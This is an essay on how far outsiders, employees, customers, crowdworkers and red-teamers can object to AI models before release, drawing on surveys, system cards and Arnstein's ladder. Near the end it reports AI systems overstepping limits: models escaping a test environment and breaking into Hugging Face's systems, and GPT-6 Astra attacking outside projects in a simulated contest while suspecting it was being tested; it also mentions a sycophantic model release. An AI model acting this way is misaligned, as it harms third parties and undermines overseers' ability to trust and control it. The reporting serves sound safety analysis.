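# Whose objections reach AI developers before release and whose arrive only afterward

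## How an objection can reach an AI developer

Companies that develop AI models test them before release and usually let some outsiders take part. Pre-release consultation is any arrangement in which people outside the development team test or comment on a system before the developer releases it. These people may be security specialists, academics, large customers, or members of the public who fill in a survey. Everyone else first encounters the system after release, and many of the people it affects never use it. These affected non-users include job applicants whose CVs an employer's software ranks and people whose faces appear in fabricated pictures.

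Any of these people may have a sound objection, but they cannot all raise it at the same time. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes a 1980 passage in which the technology scholar David Collingridge explained why the timing matters. Early in the life of a technology, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify the effort. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". An early objection from someone who already knows what the harm looks like would ease this dilemma by supplying the missing knowledge while change is still easy. This is the main argument for consulting early, and it holds only if the developer asks people who know something its own staff do not.

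### The stages of a release

Developers of general-purpose models follow roughly the order below, though the steps overlap and teams often go back a step. Nobody needs a say in every decision. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes a "decision sieve", in which a project team passes each decision to the groups with something relevant to contribute.

Before any training, managers decide what the model is for, who will pay for it, which languages it should handle and what it should refuse to do. Changing these decisions at this point takes only a few meetings, but the people in those meetings are mostly employees, and outsiders normally have no way of knowing about them. Two practices can bring outsiders' objections into the discussion. Participatory design means making a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. *Co-Producing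 AI* (2025) traces the practice to Scandinavian workplaces and lists workshops, role-playing and prototyping among its present methods. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a project could harm and how, which its sponsors complete before they decide. Unlike participatory design, it can be done without speaking to the people it concerns.

Training comes next and costs the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, divides it into data preparation, pre-training and post-training. Workers first collect and filter the data. If a photographer objects to the use of her pictures at this point, developers can easily remove them. Pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from the data, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Once it is finished, there may be no full remedy for her objection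 short of repeating the run. Post-training, which adjusts how the model behaves, needs far less computing but a great deal of human labour, and developers alternate it with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They can therefore address complaints about how a model answers much later than complaints about what it learned from. Apart from staff, the people best placed to complain during post-training are the contract workers who write and rate sample answers, though questioning the product is not part of their job.

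Internal testing, or first-party evaluation, is testing by the developer itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, tested its models at the time. Automated question sets measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks", and separate safety evaluations looked for dangerous behaviour. An employee could object at any of these points, but acting on the objection would mean another round of post-training and some delay. A failed test for harm by a malicious user could block a launch, whereas OpenAI used its measures of deception and hallucination (confident falsehood) more to track progress. In the same document, it promised to let behaviour problems block launches in future.

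Outsiders can also raise objections by testing a model. The best-known form of outside testing is red-teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Companies also do it with their own staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and try one prompt after another to make it do that. Even if every attempt fails, the model may still have weaknesses. CSET also points out that a company's predictions about its model's effects shape which testers it chooses and which scenarios it gives them. People harmed in ways the company did not foresee are therefore unlikely to be in the pool from which it draws testers.

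Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone other than the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines such assessments as ones that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. On that definition, the outsider checks claims that have already been made. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, its raw reasoning text and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An objection made on such terms is sure to reach the company but can be made public only with the company's consent. Because the model is complete by then, the realistic remedies are delay, an extra safeguard or more post-training.

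Early-access partners also see the model at about this time. These are customers or organisations that receive a model before general release in return for feedback. Their complaints carry commercial weight and concern their own uses. Ordinary users may also take part without volunteering. OpenAI described giving a candidate model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. Such a trial is more open-ended than red-teaming, because nobody tells the users what to look for. But it records only what users do, so it misses objections from people who are affected by the model but don't use it. Changing the model at this stage can also delay the launch and disrupt the plans of partners who have already built on it.

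Before a launch, someone at the company weighs the objections it has received and decides whether to release the model. The developer of a major model usually publishes it with a system card, which describes the model's testing, risks and safeguards. For most outsiders, the card is the first chance to see what the testers looked for, so anyone who finds a gap in it is objecting to a model that has already been released. If the developer also lets people download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies.

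Collingridge's dilemma applies unevenly to AI systems, because developers can make some changes easily after launch. On a Friday in April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Late on Sunday it altered the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Developers can also fine-tune a model after launch, or connect it to new sources of facts, without repeating pre-training. They can therefore fix a fault of tone quickly even if the objection arrives after launch, though not for anyone it has already hurt. An objection to the training data, or to the existence of the product, becomes harder to meet over time. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that each update is also a new decision,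 and people who helped to shape the original design may have no say in it.

People have more ways to object once a system is public. Users can press a rating button, write to the company or complain on social media. Anyone can go to a journalist. Researchers can test the public version and publish what they find, people with a legal claim can sue, and regulators can investigate and, where the law allows, impose a fine or order a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists accountability mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane drew up for international bodies, and several apply here: courts, supervising institutions, consumer and investor choices, and fear of damage to reputation. All of these work by penalizing a company for its conduct, and none requires the company to have consulted anyone before release. People who are affected by a system but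 don't use it have fewer of these options than customers do. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot cancel the employer's subscription and may not know that a model was involved.

### Three meanings of "representative"

Developers cannot ask everyone, so they ask some people and hope that these can stand for the rest. Such a group is usually called "representative", a word with several easily confused meanings. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word's history and concludes that it "can rarely stand alone". Three of its meanings matter for consultation.

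Under proportional representation, a group's share of the testers equals its share of the population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) calls such a sample a miniature. It suits questions about how common an opinion or a problem is. It cannot match the population in every respect at once, because a small sample has too few people to fill every combination of age, sex, income and other traits. Before sampling, developers must also choose which population to copy, since a product's users, a country's residents and the people the product affects are seldom the same.

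Coverage requires a sample to include at least one member of every relevant group, but the groups' shares of the sample need not match their shares of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare this to Noah's Ark. In testing, coverage means that at least some testers can notice the harms to each group, though they need not always belong to it. Chasalow and Levy describe how an American farming magazine in 1862 asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops. These reporters were useful because they knew more than the average farmer, and nobody expected them to be typical.

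A mandate concerns a relation between people, not a resemblance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political theorists commonly look for authorisation, a process by which someone gains the standing to act for others, and accountability, which lets those others demand an explanation or remove the person. A trade union delegate has a mandate, but a union member whom a company picks from a list of volunteers does not, however typical of the membership that person may be.

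A group of testers can match the population, include the people a system might harm, or have authority to negotiate for others, and an invented case shows that one of these doesn't guarantee the rest. A city plans to buy an AI phone line that takes complaints about neighbours and ranks them for its inspectors. The developer recruits 100 residents as testers and matches them to the city's population by age, sex, ethnicity and income. Suppose that one resident in 200 stammers, and that the system cuts off callers who pause. If stammering is unrelated to the traits used for matching, the chance that no tester stammers is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the group will probably miss the fault. It also doesn't help the neighbours who are complained about, because every tester plays the caller. The developer could swap in two people who stammer and two whom inspectors have visited after a malicious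 report. The group would then cover these harms but no longer match the population, since 2% of testers would stammer instead of 0.5%. The four new testers also couldn't accept a compromise on behalf of anyone else, because the developer chose them. A tenants' association's elected chair could bargain for its members, but might know nothing about stammering.

Which meaning of "representative" matters depends on the purpose. Someone hunting for failures needs participants who cover the range of people affected, while a company that wants to know what most people would prefer needs a sample that mirrors the population. A developer can say that a community agreed to something only if the community authorized the participants to speak for it. Problems arise when a developer's participants are representative in one sense and it takes credit for another. Chasalow and Levy warn that the label can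 lend legitimacy to a process that gives the people in question no power, and that arguments over who is representative can crowd out the question of whether to deploy the technology at all.

### Arnstein's ladder

The standard scale for how much power a process gives participants comes from city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) examined American urban-renewal and anti-poverty programmes whose officials all claimed to involve residents, and sorted their practices into eight rungs. The American Planning Association's *Building That Well-Known Ladder of Citizen Participation* calls the article perhaps the most formative document on participation in planning practice.

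The two lowest rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein did not count these as participation. The next three rungs are forms of what she called tokenism. Informing tells people what will happen, often too late for them to affect it. Consultation asks for their views through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and hearings, but doesn't assure them that those views will count. Placation gives a few of them seats on an advisory committee, or on a board where others hold the majority. Real power begins with partnership, in which the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. Delegated power gives citizens the dominant say over a programme, through a majority of seats or a veto, and citizen control puts them in charge of running it.

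Two of Arnstein's cases show how far apart the rungs are. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured proposals such as a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents rewrote the participation section of the city's grant application, and the city submitted their version word for word. The residents' council gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for staff and organising, and the right to review every plan and negotiate over differences before it went to the city council. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best when the citizens' leaders answered to an organised base and the group could hire and fire its own experts. The first condition amounts to a mandate, and a tester whom the developer selects and pays meets neither condition.

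Writers on AI have adapted the scale. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for checking AI projects, reduces it to four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) builds a shorter ladder from information, consent and agency. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a "consultative mode", in which researchers draw out people's preferences and values and then do the analysis themselves.

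Arnstein's ladder helps to distinguish between being consulted about an AI release, being heard, and changing the decision, which company announcements easily run together. People have been consulted if the developer asked them. To be heard, they need someone with authority over the release to consider their objection and give reasons for the answer. They change the decision if the developer releases something different, releases it later, or doesn't release it at all because of what they said. Arnstein used "heard" more loosely, writing that people on the consultation rung may be heard but lack the power to make anyone heed them.

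People on a low rung can still change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, since local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same storekeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to work on credit institutions instead. This was consultation, so the residents would have had no means of insisting if the planners had ignored them. The rung therefore measures the influence people can count on, and to learn what they achieved one has to compare the plan before and after they spoke.

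Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder is also harder to apply to AI. Residents of a Philadelphia neighbourhood could find one another and form a council, but the people whose applications a model ranks may live anywhere and may not know the model exists. A developer looking for a partner with a mandate will therefore often find no organisation to negotiate with and will have to pick individuals itself.

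## How companies choose whom to consult

Developers mostly leave the choice of whom to consult to their own engineers, executives and lawyers. The best evidence on how they choose is Kallina, Bohné and Singh's *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares official advice on consultation with what people who build AI systems say they do. It reviews 56 guidance documents, none written by companies, from 29 organisations including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. It also reports a survey of 130 practitioners and interviews of about an hour each with ten of them. Most of the survey questions concerned a specific system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to report good intentions instead of actual practice.

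Official advisers and practitioners want different things from consultation. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommend it as a way to shift power towards the communities a system affects, and 22 as a way to foresee harm. Only 11% of the practitioners said they involved outsiders to give affected people a say. Their most common reasons were to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Fewer practitioners (28%) cited legal requirements, but those who did ranked them near the top.

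### Who decides, and when

When asked who decides which people to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the company's lawyers. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% a user researcher, though talking to outsiders is a large part of a user researcher's job.

A team that wants to know whether customers will like a product has little reason to ask before it has something to show them. Respondents mostly involved outsiders by testing a prototype with them (42%) or watching how easily they could use the system (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, once they had "something that we can give away or show". By then management had decided what the system was for, so outsiders could get small changes made, such as moving a button, but were too late to question the project. None of the ten had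 worked out a system's purpose together with its intended users or with non-users it would affect, and only three had used outside opinion to check whether the purpose was worth pursuing.

Outsiders may also give unwelcome answers. Seven interviewees said that what outsiders told them might clash with the beliefs of managers or colleagues, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar account from an employee of a large AI company, who recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, but they show how a company can consult people without taking their answers into account.

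### Who gets left out

In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, typical end users took part in developing 58% of the systems, and experts in the relevant field in 23%. Developers involved the general public in only 4% and affected non-users in 11%, although 28% of respondents said their system affected the public and 32% said it affected non-users. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no statistically significant difference for any group.

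| Group | Developers involved it when they expected to affect it | Developers involved it when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 60 of 97 systems (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

Of the 37 survey respondents who expected their system to affect the public, 34 reported that the public had no involvement in building it. Developers involved the public nearly four times as often when they expected to affect it, but only five of the 130 systems had involved the public at all, so the test couldn't distinguish this difference from chance. Kallina and colleagues conclude that involvement was independent of impact, but the numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Some respondents may also have understood the categories loosely, since eight reported involving affected non-users in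 systems that they said affected no such people.

Regulation seems mainly to bring in more professionals. In regulated industries, 17% of the systems had an outside risk assessor, compared with 2% elsewhere, and the company's lawyers took part twice as often. Members of the public did not take part more often (3% compared with 5%). Affected non-users did (17% compared with 5%), but that difference was no longer significant after correction for fifteen comparisons.

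It is hard to know how far these figures apply to the largest developers. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected for related skills such as coding and added screening questions. Most respondents were men, most lived in Europe, and 78% had worked on AI systems for three years or less. About two-thirds of their systems were for use inside an organisation. The paper gives respondents' industries and roles but not how many, if any, worked at frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models. Kallina and colleagues suspect their survey attracted people who already cared about involving outsiders, in which case practice elsewhere may be worse.

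Evidence from inside the commercial labs is older and thinner. Between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's launch, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies of various sizes and three outside specialists. Most were interested in public participation, but they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than ones they had used. The method they mentioned most was asking people outside the company, generally experts, to comment on a product's design or usability. One interviewee mocked how little it took for a company to call itself fair: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." Several labs have since run public-input exercises on how a model should behave, so these interviews are best read as a record of the labs' early practice.

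### Customers who see the model early

Release announcements give a more recent picture, and customers are prominent in them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gathered feedback on "real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners", according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card's introduction does not identify the partners. The phrase "real use cases" suggests that OpenAI wanted to learn whether the model could do the partners' work.

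Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named some of its testers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Stripe, a payments company, reported that the model took a day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months. IMC, a trading firm, tried it on trading analysis. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5 to Select Groups* also quotes the chief product officer of GitHub, which hosts software projects, on his company's early testing. Anthropic described the customer comments it published as a selection, and a launch announcement is unlikely to include complaints. The partners may well have made some, since a business that plans to build on a model wants its faults fixed, but readers can't tell what the complaints were, if any, or whether Anthropic changed anything in response. The introduction to Anthropic's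 *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published that November, reports that "testers" found the new models communicate more clearly, but it doesn't describe their complaints or any resulting changes either.

Google's testers range from chosen partners to millions of volunteers. In July 2026 it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else* describes a programme with limited places for "power users" who enjoy trying out new technology. Google (2026) also announces test features for its Workspace office software on a forum that only registered customers can read. The aggregator Particle.news reported in *Google Teases New Home Speaker After 3.5 Million Test Gemini for Home* that over 3.5 million people had opted in to early access to Google's household assistant.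 Visitors whose voices the device picks up have not agreed to take part.

Companies also give early access to help defenders prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could secure their systems before such skills became widely available. Google set up a similar programme, the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as open to governments and trusted partners. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that selected defenders received that model first. Weeks later Google did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin,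 2026).

These defenders get extra time to find flaws more than a chance to raise objections. Their work can benefit other people. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, so patients may be safer because of testing they never heard about. But looking for flaws in software is a different job from judging whether, or on what terms, a company should release the model.

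Ordinary early-access partners miss different problems. An employer testing a new model for ranking CVs will notice if the model is slow or if the shortlist is full of unsuitable people. It probably won't notice a good applicant whom the model wrongly rejected, because that person never reaches an interview. Even a conscientious employer could therefore report that everything worked.

### Employees

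Staff can object earlier than any customer because they often know about a project while it is still a plan. In July 2026, an unusually large number did so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier labs, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, but the number kept growing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 a few days after publication. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

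The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It still did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down later, and they turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

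Some of the most senior people in the industry signed this objection themselves, and they said that one company could not act on it without the others, so reaching someone senior enough may not always be enough. Their claim is convenient for executives, but it may also be true. If it is, better channels inside a single company won't be enough for objections to the overall pace of development. They could still work for objections to a particular product, because a company can usually fix its own product without anyone else's agreement.

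Employees sometimes speak up for people who will never use the product, such as those under surveillance. Nearly a thousand staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

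An employee can object only to harms that he or she knows about, and may get nowhere even then. One practitioner whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group. Management responded that it would "do a bit" once bad press affected the company's numbers. Before any outsider could have raised the objection, it had reached people with the power to act on it, but they were interested only in the company's reputation.

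Contract workers also encounter AI systems early, but with much less standing than employees. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* draws on interviews with twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One of them, given the pseudonym Katie, labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. She stopped after a batch of photographs of border crossings made her realise that her work could serve purposes she opposed. Another, a content moderator called Fiona, had agreed to work that her employer described as slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. A third, Falen, labelled mental-health sessions for a company that let her turn down distressing ones. All three learned something about the data or its use that a developer might want to know. But the choices they described were to do a task, refuse it or leave, and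 a developer can't tell from any of these what is wrong with the product.

### Four reasons for asking so few people

Companies have reasons besides a lack of interest to consult only a narrow range of people. They want to protect secrets, release quickly and control costs, and no one obviously represents a product's billions of potential users.

Secrecy is the least convincing of these reasons. An unreleased model is valuable, and one person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that even publishing the details of a consultation might give away intellectual property. Yet OpenAI let nearly 200 partners try GPT-5.5 before its release. A company that can trust that many organisations could presumably trust a few disability charities or tenants' associations on the same terms. The case for secrecy is stronger when a model could help criminals break into computers, and vetting makes sense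 there. But people don't need access to a model to say what it should be for or what it should refuse to do. In July 2026 Google was already talking publicly about its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4, as 9to5Google reported. It could have asked outsiders these questions then without showing them anything.

Speed is a more serious constraint. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant safeguards that blocked some harmless requests. Proper consultation takes time. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, a developer of public-sector tools said that a lot of time went into conversations to check the team's assumptions, and he wanted longer project timelines. A company that takes this time while its rivals don't may lose customers.

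Still, frontier labs do wait when they think the danger is great enough or when a government insists. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to defenders about two months before the general release of a model of the same class. US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Consultation need not add months to every launch, because a lab that releases several models a year could recruit a panel once and consult it each time.

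Interviewees for *Secondary Stakeholders* received $25 for about an hour. At that rate, a thousand interviews would cost $25,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. Finding the right people and employing staff who know how to work with them costs more. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that many practitioners lacked those skills and that it was often unclear whose job the work was. One was interested in doing more of this work but thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.

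Companies pay for feedback when they expect to benefit from it. Particle.news reports that testers' comments on Google's household assistant led to roughly 2,500 bug fixes. Fixing bugs helps a company keep its customers, but addressing a harm reported by a non-user may mean spending money on someone who will never pay the company anything. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that five years of headlines about the tech industry's practices had not affected share prices or revenue. If that's right, a company has little financial reason to look for such harms, even if asking non-users about them would cost little.

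The hardest problem for developers of a general-purpose model is that there is no obvious representative to consult. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system open to the public, and one researcher in the study said that nobody could get consent from every person whose work is in a large dataset. Vague questions also make consultation harder. Groves and colleagues heard about a project that asked members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Product teams got clearer answers because they could show people something specific.

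But this can't explain most of the gaps in Kallina and colleagues' survey. Many respondents were building a system for one organisation, and 42 had already recognised that their system would affect people who didn't use it. In 36 of those cases, the developers involved none of these people. They may have had trouble finding the right ones, but they weren't trying to represent all of humanity.

A company that only wants to find faults can consult people who have no mandate to represent others. If it wants to bargain over terms, some groups already have representatives. Hollywood's writers, who went on strike partly over AI, have a union. Where a group has no such body, a go-between may help, as agricultural advisers did for a researcher in the *Secondary Stakeholders* study who was designing AI tools with wary farmers. A developer's early-access partners could also act as go-betweens. For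 example, a recruitment firm testing a model could bring in a few job applicants, including some the model has rejected.

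## Who is in the red-teaming pools

Which objections reach developers before a release depends heavily on who does the red-teaming. In 2022 Anthropic's pool was a few hundred gig workers. By 2026 the outside testers whom OpenAI and Anthropic named were mostly organisations that specialise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and programs did much of the searching for flaws. The companies were publishing less about the individuals who took part.

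### From crowdworkers to experts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early testers in unusual detail. They were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker held conversations with a model and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic suggested some topics but let the workers choose their own, and it did not define harm for them. After each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model that scored replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to make its chatbots safer. The workers' own ideas of harm therefore shaped the models.

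Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 were white (82%, against a census figure of about 76%) and 74 (64%) had at least a college degree, roughly twice the national share. One person chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", although nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic. The survey counted each respondent under a single heading, so a few more Hispanic respondents may have chosen "white". Two people were 65 or over. The group was fairly mixed by the standards of the technology industry, with slightly more women than men, but it included nobody under 25, and young adults would soon be among the heaviest users of chatbots.

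Even these figures may not describe the people who did most of the testing. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Anthropic collected the survey anonymously and could not connect anyone's answers to their attacks. Few of the 50 may have filled it in. A pool can therefore look broad while a small group with time to spare makes most of the attacks, so a developer that wants to know whose harms it has covered needs to count attempts as well as people.

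Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their crowdworkers had. They contrasted these workers with the specialists who had tested DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and raised copyright, a problem missing from the crowdworkers' attacks. OpenAI used specialists again for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It recruited more than 50 experts and acknowledged in the system card that the group leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

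The next large pool was broader. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They reported expertise in 26 fields, including anthropology, child safety, healthcare, law and linguistics as well as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI asked them to test the model's existing safeguards, but also to explore what it could do and look for new risks, so they could report problems that nobody at the company had thought of.

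OpenAI counts the pool's languages and fields separately. The 45 languages and 26 fields make 1,170 combinations, and a hundred or so people can cover only a fraction of them. The pool might have included a child-safety expert and a Swahili speaker but nobody who could judge how the model talks to a child in Swahili. Readers can't tell from the language count how many testers used the model in their first language, or whether one person accounted for three of the 45. OpenAI's description of the pool also leaves out age, income and disability, which Anthropic had at least partly recorded two years earlier.

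Ten people tested unfinished versions of GPT-4o from March 2024, 30 tested a version with early safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, which ended in late June. These numbers add up to 170, so many testers must have joined more than one phase. OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable tests and, in some cases, new training data. Testing also turned up rare cases in which the model imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when this happens. It found that the filter could end more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and said it still had to solve this problem.

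### The outside testers of 2026

Two system cards from September 2026 show how the pools have changed: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Some of the tests concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is trained to refuse, and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read.

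| Outside tester | Model | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to prompt injection |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | GPT-6 Astra | Whether the model breaks rules or sabotages research |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Biological knowledge, and safeguards against its misuse |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
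| Four unnamed private organisations | GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ability to speed up AI research |
| Workers from data-work platforms | Anthropic's models in general | Comparing replies, safety evaluation and adversarial testing |

OpenAI describes its outside testers as organisations. It does not report how many people took part, what languages they spoke or which countries they came from, and it does not name the people from the four private organisations. There may be good reasons for this. A firm that looks for weaknesses in a model with dangerous skills could itself become a target, and SecureBio's testers need expertise in biology, whatever their ages. But a list of organisations doesn't let readers look for gaps in the testing as they could with GPT-4o, when OpenAI gave enough detail for them to ask whether anyone had tested the voice feature in Bengali.

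Anthropic still hires crowdworkers through data-work platforms, and adversarial testing is still part of their job. It discloses much less about them than it did in 2022, when it published their ages, ethnicities and disabilities. The crowdworker section of its 2026 system card is one paragraph about fair pay and safe workplaces. The 2022 details appeared in a research paper, which has more room for them than a system card, so Anthropic may still collect them. But readers of that section cannot tell whether crowdworkers have become more or less like the public.

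Anthropic ran most of the tests on its model in-house. The card has separate sections on outside testing for AI research ability, the strength of the cyber safeguards and prompt injection, all of which concern severe misuse or loss of control. For political bias, child safety and languages, its table of contents lists standard evaluations and question sets. The language section, for example, reports scores on two multilingual question sets. Such scores can show that a model knows less in one language than another, and Anthropic acknowledges that "output quality varies by language", but the scores are less likely to reveal that a polite reply sounds insulting in Tamil.

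The companies also use some of the same organisations. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in the summer and Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, has a section on METR's report, so METR tested the following version too. Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests appear in OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos 5. Using the same testers repeatedly makes models easier to compare, but if one of these organisations has a blind spot, several companies are likely to share it.

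### The case for specialists

Astra was the first model to reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls "Critical", which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A mistake in assessing such a model could hurt a very large number of people. A panel of ordinary users would be unlikely to catch it, because people without training can recognize a racist reply but can't tell whether a laboratory procedure would work.

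Two results in the card would have been misleading without experts to judge them. When OpenAI set Astra to attack a web browser, the model appeared to succeed after 29 hours. Specialists then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had it try again on the public version. That took another 12 hours. In biology, SecureBio recorded the first reply it had seen earn full marks on a test of evading safety screening, but its expert reviewers doubted that the plan was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice.

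Outside specialists can also disagree with a developer about what counts as a failure. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe biology requests safely, and 97% of those with both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio drew up its own list of requests it thought a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9% of them. The two sets of questions were different, and OpenAI notes that SecureBio had earlier found large differences in risk among the replies that a model did not refuse.

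AISI's work on Astra is the best argument for outside testing in the card, because it revealed behavior that OpenAI's own test had not. OpenAI had given the model very hard hacking exercises with a tempting but forbidden target nearby, and Astra never attacked it. AISI, which is part of the British government, drew on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects and placed Astra in a simulated contest where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra targeted outside projects in 60 of 499 runs in which the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

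OpenAI knew of AISI's objection, since it printed the findings in the card. It released Astra the day it published the card, and in its account of the AISI tests it doesn't mention any resulting change to the model or the launch. It had other protections in place, including a monitor that can interrupt a conversation when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions. It is unclear whether the finding came too late to matter or whether OpenAI weighed it and judged the protections sufficient.

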